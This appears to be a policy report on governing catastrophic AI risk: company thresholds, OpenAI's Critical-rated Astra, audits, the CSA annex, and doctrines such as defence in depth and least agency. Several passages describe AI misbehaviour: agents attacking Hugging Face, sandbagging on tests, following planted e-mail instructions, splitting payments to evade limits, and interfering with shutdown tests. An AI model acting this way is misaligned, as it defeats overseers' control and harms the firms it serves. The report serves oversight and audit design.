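
| Framework | Harms with thresholds | Safeguards they trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | At "High", safeguards before release and security for the weights; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
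| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a model; automated research | For known weapons, filters that check conversations as they happen, and security against most non-state thieves |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that might undermine human control | A written safety argument that the company reviews before release, and a recommended RAND security level |

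OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry depend heavily on the user's expertise. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic training make a known threat. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could therefore follow it faithfully and pay little attention to an incident that kills 60 people.

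Anthropic makes a similar distinction with two thresholds, which its safety reports abbreviate as CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with a basic technical background. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and the people helped may be a team that includes experts. A model can cross CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic then has to guard against misuse by amateurs, but doesn't conclude that the model would transform an expert team's work.

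Version 3.0 of Anthropic's main policy has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate document published to comply with SB 53. A model could therefore reach the top of OpenAI's scale for an ability that Anthropic's main policy doesn't grade, so "the highest level reached" isn't comparable across companies.

Google DeepMind recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research entirely. Stronger security for the research models makes sense because a thief could use one to build a model that helps with weapons, and governments would probably try harder to steal it. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, a risk covered by the EU rules but not by the state laws.

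### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra from a first warning to release in about four weeks. The pathway to catastrophe is a cyberattack that no longer depends on scarce human experts. According to JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the Critical threshold covers models that can, without step-by-step human guidance, find unknown flaws, build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) or plan whole attacks on hardened targets.

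OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out abilities at this level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments. After more tests, it decided that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and published the decision on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). JOPR reports that the evidence included public and private benchmarks, and that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development. A perfect score means the test was too easy to find the model's limit, so the expert assessments probably mattered a good deal to the decision.

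OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while its evidence about Astra was still preliminary. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, gives two reasons for tightening monitoring and containment throughout training. These were the evidence about Astra and an attack that OpenAI's own agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack a week late, as Fortune (2026) reports, and responded by pausing new training for two weeks, increasing its monitoring of agents and improving the isolation of its test environments. Astra was not involved in the attack. For Astra itself, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's tool use, and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

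The release on 3 September came with further restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant the extra safety work to stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes flag innocent work, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT might have to review the flagged action, but if software is connected directly to the model, the task stops. If the firm's e-mail assistant ran on Astra, a filter could mistake something in the mail for an attack and stop the task with half the invoices unpaid.

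"Critical" is a judgement about ability, and OpenAI did not treat it as a bar to release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as both the company's first model at the Critical level and the most capable one it has ever broadly deployed. The case for release therefore rests on the safeguards. If somebody gets around them, they gain access to an ability that OpenAI places at the top of its scale.

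The threshold also overlaps with the state laws. An attack that Astra carried out by itself would meet their test for conduct, and the possibility of such attacks put Astra at Critical. If a gang guided Astra through an attack on every hospital, it would be using the same ability, but the attack might fall outside the legal definition.

### Six risks and seven dimensions

Company thresholds suit some catastrophic risks better than others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin uses "catastrophic" only for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. That number of deaths is tens of thousands of times the figure in the state laws.

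For each risk, Chin draws a pathway from a hazard through an event to its consequences and marks where people could intervene. In the biological case, the hazard is a tool for designing biological agents. A malicious actor uses the tool to help make and release an agent, and people die. Developers can limit the tool's abilities, and governments can prepare for a pandemic. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, useful AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and eventually many of them can't afford what they need. Because everybody wants the useful AI, there is no obvious place for a safeguard at the beginning. Most of the measures have to come later, in how society distributes income and work.

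Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether somebody means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do
- entity: whether humans, AIs or both cause it
- polarity: whether one agent is enough or the harm comes from several interacting
- linearity: whether causes lead to effects in a simple chain or through feedback and cascades
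- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of earlier effects

Each value on a dimension suggests kinds of measures, even for a risk that nobody has mapped. For non-linear risks, for example, Chin recommends STPA, the method for finding accidents in which every part works as designed. The dimensions also show a gap in capability testing. CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control, which Chin chose because frontier developers already test for the abilities behind them, have the same value on five of the seven dimensions. In all three, a competent AI does direct harm through a simple chain of events, without needing a second agent. Capability tests suit such cases because there is one model to test for one ability. They reveal little about harm that comes from thousands of ordinary models acting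 on each other. Chin's historical parallel is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another erased almost $1 trillion in share value, most of which came back within half an hour. Testing any of those programs on its own might well have revealed nothing alarming.

The labels are less reliable. Chin classes the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning confined mainly to those directly involved, which seems inconsistent with a pandemic. The section on gradual loss of control gives its competency as "variable", but the summary table lists it as "competent". Chin also doesn't estimate how likely or severe any of the six risks is. Each pathway is only one of many possible scenarios, and the one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. The paper is more useful for noticing what a list of thresholds leaves out than for ranking what the list contains.

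### What the tests can miss

Thresholds cover only the pathways to harm that somebody has already thought of, so signatories of the EU Code must keep looking for further systemic risks, run open-ended tests for unexpected results, and take account of near misses. This helps with an unfamiliar ability in a single model. It probably helps less with something like the flash crash, because a developer sees its own model but not everything the model will interact with.

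Tests can also miss an ability that the developer was looking for. Suppose a model has a one in twenty chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. If testers try it 30 times, there is about a 21% chance (0.95^30) that they see no successes. They might then report that the model can't do the task, while an attacker who made another 30 attempts would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would fix this problem. It is harder to know whether the testers gave the model good enough tools and instructions, or whether the model recognised the test and did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

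Under the Code, testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and they need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide an ability. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. The safety margin covers some of what testers still miss. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August follows similar logic, because the company acted when it could no longer rule the ability out, without waiting to prove it. That approach protects against uncertain results, but not against a test that wrongly indicates the ability is absent.

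A model's abilities can also change after testing. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety report. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing abilities, which may be right, but an agent that runs continuously gets many more attempts than a tester with a deadline. Signatories of the Code must update their reports when the way a model is built into products changes materially, and always-on agents seem to be such a change.

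### Developers as their own judges

Each of the three companies wants to sell its model, and its own staff set the threshold, run the tests, choose the safeguards and accept the residual risk. The state laws leave most of this arrangement in place. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its thresholds and comply with its own framework, but the developer decides what the thresholds are. This gives developers an incentive to keep their thresholds vague, because strict, precise ones are easier to break and easier for the state to enforce.

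Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so checking depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. In the law's findings, legislators argue that voluntary reporting had been too uneven to protect the public, and that a transparency law lets the state learn about risks without burdening smaller companies. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's Department of Financial Services may go further, since it can write detailed rules.

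The EU is stricter on this point. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they can't find any after a proper search, or unless the new model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. The developer itself judges whether the new model is more dangerous, partly from benchmark scores. The AI Office receives the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it.

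Developers can reply that nobody else knows their models as well, and that Astra proves the method can constrain them. OpenAI gave its own product its highest cyber rating, said so publicly before it was certain, and accepted restrictions that will annoy paying customers. This is evidence that a threshold can make a company act against its commercial interest, but it is a single case that the company had good reason to publicise. If a developer decided from a doubtful result that a model fell just below the threshold, outsiders might see only an ordinary product launch.

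## Can a control against catastrophe be audited?

To check a developer's safeguards, an outside auditor needs a requirement precise enough for the company to fail, and evidence that the company didn't produce just for the audit. Auditors have both when they check payrolls or password security, but nobody has finished writing the requirements for catastrophic AI risks. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes security controls for cloud computing, plans to add them to its existing catalogue by December 2027.

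### The AI Controls Matrix

That catalogue is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the previous version (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It includes CSA's whole cloud computing catalogue, so many of its controls concern encryption keys, data centres and staff. One domain, Model Security, is not in the cloud catalogue. Its 13 controls cover subjects such as model tampering and theft of model weights.

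CSA assigns the controls to five roles: model provider, cloud provider, application provider, a provider that links AI services together, and customer. For the e-mail assistant, the company that trained the model would protect the weights, the vendor that built the assistant would deal with planted instructions, and the firm would decide who may approve a payment. An auditor who finds a control missing therefore knows whom to ask.

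CSA also publishes crosswalks from the AICM to other frameworks. Bregkou gives these counts:

| Framework | AICM controls it fully matches | Partly matches | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

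The low match with NIST is less of a concern because the AI RMF describes aims and leaves infrastructure to catalogues such as SP 800-53. Similarly, AIUC-1 leaves 97 of its 104 unmatched controls to other standards by design, since they concern things like physical security. The other seven include one on prompt injection and one on rehearsing the response to an AI incident.

All of these counts come from taking each AICM control and looking for a counterpart in the other framework, so a legal duty with no counterpart in the AICM wouldn't appear in the table. A firm that had put all 247 controls in place therefore couldn't conclude that it complied with the EU AI Act.

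### Who checks the answers

A company can demonstrate its use of the AICM through an assurance programme called STAR for AI, which lists the results in a public registry. The programme's basic document is a questionnaire of 320 questions about the controls. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels of the programme, the first of which has an optional extra check.

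| Level | Who assesses | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | The company | Its own answers to the questionnaire |
| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | An automated service | The same answers |
| Level 2 | An outside assessor | An audit under ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) or SOC 2 (an accountant's report on a service company's controls), extended with the AICM |

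Suppose the assistant's vendor answers that a person must approve every payment to a new account. At Level 1, a customer learns that the vendor makes this claim. The automated check may catch a vague or missing answer, but it would have trouble catching a false one because its only input is the answers. A Level 2 assessor can ask for the settings of the approval gate, the list of people who may approve, and the log for twenty payments that the assessor picks.

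Level 2 was originally open only to organisations with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it in November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first holders. Linford & Company, an audit firm, describes Level 2 in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* as a third-party assessment that requires that certificate and a questionnaire that has passed the automated check. This can be read as an outside audit of how the company manages its AI, plus a software check of what the company wrote about its controls. In *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, CSA called the scheme an "initial version" to fill a need while assessment methods develop. CSA now describes the AICM controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed", but a customer who sees the badge should still ask which controls the assessor tested directly.

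The registry also covers agents to some extent. SecurityBrief UK reports that a listed company can now display its AIUC-1 certificate there, if it has one. The certificate requires a third-party assessment of the company's agents.

### The planned Catastrophic Risk Annex

In April 2026, CSA announced an annex to the AICM for catastrophic risks. According to CSA's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the annex covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour, and other large-scale, irreversible consequences for society. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that CSA created for AI security, runs the project. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports long-term AI safety work, funds it.

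Unlike the state laws, this scope sets no threshold for deaths or damage, and it emphasizes harm that a system causes by itself. It addresses misuse mainly through a plan to test resistance to jailbreaks. A company could do well on everything CSA has described so far and still have weak safeguards against a customer who wants help with a pathogen.

CSA's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) sets out four phases:

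| Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Write the controls, a catalogue of high-risk scenarios, and the evidence each control requires |
| October to December 2026 | Write test procedures, for example for jailbreaks, tool restrictions and rollback |
| January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments with AI labs, cloud providers and other companies; train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Open the public registry to results and publish a report on the state of such controls |

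The project seems to be behind this plan, or at least less open than the plan suggested. CSA had published no control text by late November 2026, two months after the first phase should have ended. At that point CSAI Foundation's *Advancing the frontier of AI security & safety* (2026) still described the project as defining its controls. The project's own page, CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, allows more time, with writing to continue into 2027 and completion still set for December. (A draft annex on CSA's Labs site isn't the expert group's text, and CSA labels its Labs papers as AI-assisted.)

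The expert group consists of specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security. Members of the foundation's executive advisory committee, which includes people from frontier AI labs, may also join. Companies could therefore help write the controls that auditors later apply to them. This is normal for an industry standard, and the labs know things that nobody else does, but it's a reason to look closely at how easy the controls are to pass.

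CSA could also use the pilots to test whether auditors reach the same verdict, by having two teams assess the same system independently. Coders who classify incidents often disagree about where a safeguard belongs, and auditors may be no more consistent. CSA hasn't announced any such comparison.

### Four tests, and what an auditor could conclude

CSA has given four examples of things the annex would test. Applied to the e-mail assistant, they might look like this:

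| CSA's example | What an auditor can establish | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can bypass human approval | The payment system refused unapproved payments by every route the auditor tried | Whether another route exists, and whether the approvers read what they approve |
| Limits on actions prevent unsafe escalation | The assistant's credentials can't raise its own spending limit | Whether the limit is low enough, and whether permitted steps could add up to harm |
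| Shutdown and rollback work under pressure | The switch stopped the assistant in each drill, in a recorded time | Whether the drills were like a real emergency |
| Monitoring detects unexpected behaviour | Staff got an alarm for each odd behaviour the auditor planted | Whether they would get one for behaviour nobody thought to plant |

An auditor can refute the claim in the top row with a single bypass but can't prove it with any number of failed attempts. Inspecting the system sometimes gives stronger evidence than trying to bypass it. If the assistant's credentials let it prepare a payment but not release one, the auditor can confirm that from the permission settings without running repeated trials. The auditor then has to ask who can change those settings, and whether the assistant can edit the supplier records that the gate relies on.

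Some actions can't be rolled back, however well the firm tests its controls. The firm can restore a supplier record from last night's copy, but it can't unsend an e-mail, and it may not get a payment back. The time a shutdown takes therefore matters as much as whether it works. If the assistant can release 40 payments a minute and the switch takes three minutes to stop it, up to 120 payments can go out during a test that the firm passes. Rollback could not reverse most of the catastrophes described in the laws and company frameworks.

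CSA expects the evidence to include logs from running systems, red-team output, and incident drills. Logs are reliable evidence only if they are protected from the system they describe. If the assistant can write to the approval log, the entries may not match what happened.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Shutdown is the easiest of the four examples to count, because the assistant either stops or doesn't. If the firm runs 300 shutdown tests and every one succeeds, the result still supports a weaker claim than most people would expect.

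Let p be the true chance that a shutdown fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Tests, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
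|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

So the firm's 300 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show it. A switch that failed once in every 500 uses would pass all 300 tests more than half the time.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often people use the switch. If one firm shuts its assistant down five times a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average of one failure every 2,000 years. If 10,000 firms use the same assistant and each shuts it down that often, the same rate means five failures a year. A vendor or model developer therefore needs much stronger evidence than any one customer does. If a failure could kill people, 1 in 10,000 may be too high.

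If each test takes ten minutes, software can run 30,000 tests in 5,000 hours, or about two days on a hundred copies of the system. Testing takes much longer when the safeguard includes a person who has to notice a problem and press the button. At 20 realistic drills every working day, a firm would need about six years to complete 30,000.

The model's developer would also have released several updates by then. Strictly, each update or repair makes a new system, and the count starts again at zero. If test 212 fails and the engineers fix the cause, the 211 earlier successes were from the unrepaired system. Some of them are probably still evidence about the repaired system, but how much is a matter of opinion.

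Combining safeguards can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the payment system can freeze the account and the cloud provider can cut off the assistant's computer. If each safeguard passes 300 tests without a failure, both failure rates are probably below 1%. If they also fail independently, both would fail together less than once in 10,000 times, and the firm has run 600 tests instead of 30,000. But these tests don't show that the failures are independent. For example, if both safeguards depend on the same employee's login, one forgotten password would disable both.

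### Why the tests may not resemble the emergency

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and repeated tests often aren't. If the firm's 300 tests are ten scenarios run 30 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, the firm has learned about as much as it would from ten tests. The upper bound is then about 26%, not 1%.

The tests must also be run under the same conditions as real use, which is harder to arrange. People schedule drills for a quiet afternoon when the right staff are in. A real shutdown may be needed because an agent is flooding the network with requests, and the command to stop it may have to travel over that same network. The emergency itself can therefore disable the shutdown switch, and thousands of successful drills on a quiet network would not reveal this.

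As with capability tests, the results can also mislead if the model recognises that it's being tested. Auditors can make the tests look more like ordinary work, or put the switch where the model can't affect it, so that the model's behaviour matters less.

A failure rate is a doubtful measure of protection against attackers, because they don't pick their inputs at random. If one message in a million gets through, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker needs to find it only once. For deliberate attacks, an auditor can report how skilled the testers were, what access they had and how long they tried. Turning those findings into a rate such as "1 in 10,000" would give a false impression of precision.

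The 300 clean tests still have some value, because a badly wired switch would usually fail in the first few, and many organisations have never tested theirs.

### Laws that require or encourage audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Much of the act resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires an audit.

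Illinois requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). This duty begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to have a published safety framework begins the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the first auditors may have little history to examine. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, though it exempts some information from the state's freedom-of-information law.

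Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A published report that a developer broke its own safety rules might cost it more than that in lost customers.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly presents the act as a move from transparency to verification, but a compliance audit verifies conduct against a text, and the developer writes much of that text. The bill defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the 300 shutdown tests it promised before each release and what happened in them, but nearly anything would satisfy a promise of "appropriate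 testing". Compliance with either promise doesn't show that the developer put its capability thresholds in the right place or that the residual risk is acceptable. An outside catalogue would help with the vague promises at least. CSA plans to finish its annex a month before the Illinois audits begin, and auditors could borrow its tests if it arrives on time.

California legislators have considered two other designs. SB 813, in its early versions from 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report auditor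 misconduct. Both bills may have changed a good deal since, so anyone relying on them should check the legislature's current text.

The designs address different weaknesses, and a state could combine them. Illinois requires large developers to be audited, but each developer hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. A register like the one in AB 1405 wouldn't remove that incentive, but it would give people somewhere to complain when an auditor has plainly been too lenient.

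## Which organisational doctrines do the frameworks prescribe?

The Illinois audits will compare what a developer did with what it promised, and many of those promises concern who in the company may make which decisions. Such promises usually follow from an organisational doctrine, a standing rule about how an organisation assigns authority and acts under uncertainty. The firm with the e-mail assistant also needs doctrines because it can't write a separate control for every unusual invoice.

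### The management cycle of ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation manages AI in a repeating cycle, known in quality management as Plan-Do-Check-Act. Managers assess the risks and choose controls, put the controls into operation, check whether they work, and correct what doesn't. CertPro's *ISO 42001 AI Management System*, a certification vendor's guide, places the checking in clause 9, through measurement, internal audits and management reviews, and the correcting in clause 10. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* summarises an annex of reference controls on subjects such as roles, data quality, logs, suppliers and human oversight. An organisation may leave out some of these controls if it records why.

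At the firm, planning would mean listing "pays the wrong account" as a risk and choosing an approval gate. Someone would then check fifty payments every quarter against the suppliers' own records. If a payment was wrong, the firm would have to find the cause and change something. The technical safeguards behind this are ordinary ones, a payment log and a set of test invoices that the firm reruns whenever the model changes.

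The doctrine assumes that the system changes slowly enough for the cycle to keep up. NIST's crosswalk between its AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs the AI RMF's item on how often to review risks with the ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Neither document sets the interval. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for a new assessment after a significant change, but that only helps if the firm knows about the change. If the managers meet each January and the model's developer releases an update in February without much notice, the assistant could run for eleven months with an assessment that covers only the previous version of the model.

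Corrective action can also become a formality. CertPro says auditors look for it when they return in the second and third years of a certificate, which gives the firm a reason to close every open item before they arrive. The firm can close an item faster by sending staff a reminder than by adding a new limit to the payment system.

### Named owners and separate oversight

A management cycle needs people who are accountable for it. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles.

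| Role | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or product |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

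The doctrine behind this assumes that people manage a risk better when they are named as responsible for it, and that whoever gains from a launch is a poor judge of its safety. A release system could enforce the doctrine by blocking a new model's release until both the product head and the risk officer have signed. In the small firm, the employee who wants the invoices paid by Friday shouldn't be able to raise the payment limit.

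Separation of roles fails when it exists only on the organisation chart. A risk officer whose bonus depends on the chief executive may find it hard to delay the year's main product. The Code of Practice tries to address this by requiring companies to give these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to punish employees who raise concerns. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

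Anthropic's arrangement is partly similar. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an officer who oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, an anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company kept its main procedural promises. They would add a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability, which they think would take little effort. The rule would also create a record of who approved each release.

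### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, the Joint Commitment whose first layer mixes misuse with misbehaving models, prescribes some of the same roles in a single page. Its four layers, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe them, are:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use
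- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor

The last three layers correspond roughly to the Code's monitoring, assurance and oversight. No layer corresponds to the Code's risk owner, so the accord doesn't identify which executive is responsible for a problem the auditor finds.

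The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard, it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the one-page text does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that excludes the worst risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check this objection against the text.

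On 3 December the signatories agreed dates with the administration, according to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the companies have settled what to audit against. That may do little harm if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but a company could also hire an auditor and then write standards it already meets. The companies made a weaker commitment on their board committees, which they "will aim to" convene by the end of January.

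### Defence in depth

The doctrines above assign responsibility for noticing and fixing failures, while defence in depth concerns how many safeguards must fail before anyone is hurt. SP 800-53 includes it among its system architecture controls. Anthropic's (2026) policy history page gives a worked example, a non-binding plan from October 2024 with four layers against misuse. The first layer adjusts safeguards to the user, and the second uses fast filters to score prompts and answers while the model is writing. The third uses slower monitors to analyse the results more thoroughly, and the fourth is a response team that patches new jailbreaks.

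The doctrine assumes that the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose the firm has a mail filter, a second model that reviews each payment the assistant proposes, and a manager who approves it. Each misses 10% of planted invoices. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses are invoices that fool all three. They make up 1% of all planted invoices, and they always get through. Each layer also misses another 9% independently, so the joint figure is about

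(0.1 × 0.1) + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.0007 ≈ 1.1%

That is almost eleven times as many, though every layer is as good as before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared misses, which affects what the firm should do next. The last three rows of this table each start from the case with shared misses.

| Arrangement | Planted invoices that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three layers, independent misses | 10 |
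| Three layers, a tenth of the misses shared | 107 |
| Add a fourth layer with the same flaw | 101 |
| Halve the miss rate of all three layers | 51 |
| Cut the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth | 20 |

The filter, the second model and the manager all check the same text, so a convincing invoice may get past all three. A fourth check on that text would add almost no protection. The firm would do much better with a layer that works differently, such as a weekly limit on payments to each supplier, which doesn't depend on the text.

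Layers can miss the same attacks because of how engineers connect them. In one version of Anthropic's planned slower monitoring, a small model scans everything and calls a larger one only when something looks suspicious. This saves a lot of computing, but an attack that the smaller model misses never reaches the larger one. The plan is two years old, and Anthropic may well have built something else.

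### Assume breach and zero trust

Organisations that "assume breach" plan as though an intruder were already inside their network. Zero trust applies this doctrine to network design. SP 800-207 (2020), NIST's main guide to zero trust, tells organisations not to trust a request more because it comes from inside their own network. A checkpoint decides on each request separately, based on who is making it, what device they are using, and what they want to access. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to move towards this design.

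Anthropic's 2024 plan applied the same thinking to model weights. Nobody would have permanent access. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get another person's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone accessed them, which is useful only if a thief may already have got past the outer defences.

An organisation that assumes breach still has to decide which breaches to assume. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard it was then adopting no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The exclusion may be realistic, since few companies could stop such people, but readers need the footnote to know what "we assume breach" covers.

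Zero trust has a particular weakness with agents. When the e-mail assistant follows a planted instruction, it presents its own valid credentials, from the right computer, to a payment system it uses every day. Every check passes because the request does come from the assistant. SP 800-207 was published before most firms had heard of language models, but it gives a similar warning that an attacker might induce a software agent to do something the attacker has no right to do. The firm can respond by assuming an intruder already controls the assistant and asking what damage the assistant could do.

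### Least privilege and least agency

Under least privilege, a firm gives a system only the access its task requires, so somebody must be able to specify that access in advance. This is easy for a program that prints labels but harder for an agent told to "deal with the invoices", because the agent works out the steps for itself and could find a use for almost any permission.

OWASP's "least agency" principle limits how much an agent decides alone, as well as its privileges. For example, two assistants might both be able to release payments under $500. One releases a payment when an employee asks for it. The other chooses when and how to pay, and retries after a refusal. Although their privileges are identical, only the second can get around the limit by splitting a $5,000 invoice into eleven payments. Engineers can reduce the second assistant's agency with a fixed list of steps, a cap on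 the number of actions per task, and a rule that sends refused payments to a person.

Both doctrines tend to weaken with use. The firm bought the assistant to save staff time, and every restriction reduces that saving. For example, somebody lets it update supplier records in March because the bookkeeper is ill, and by summer nobody remembers that this was an exception. Permissions that expire, like temporary access to weights in Anthropic's plan, would help because the firm would have to renew the exception deliberately.

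### Human oversight under Article 14

The usual doctrine for decisions that firms do not want to leave to software is to put a person in charge. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For most uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

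Experiments give reason to doubt the assumption behind Article 14 that a competent person who can overrule the machine will do so when it is wrong.

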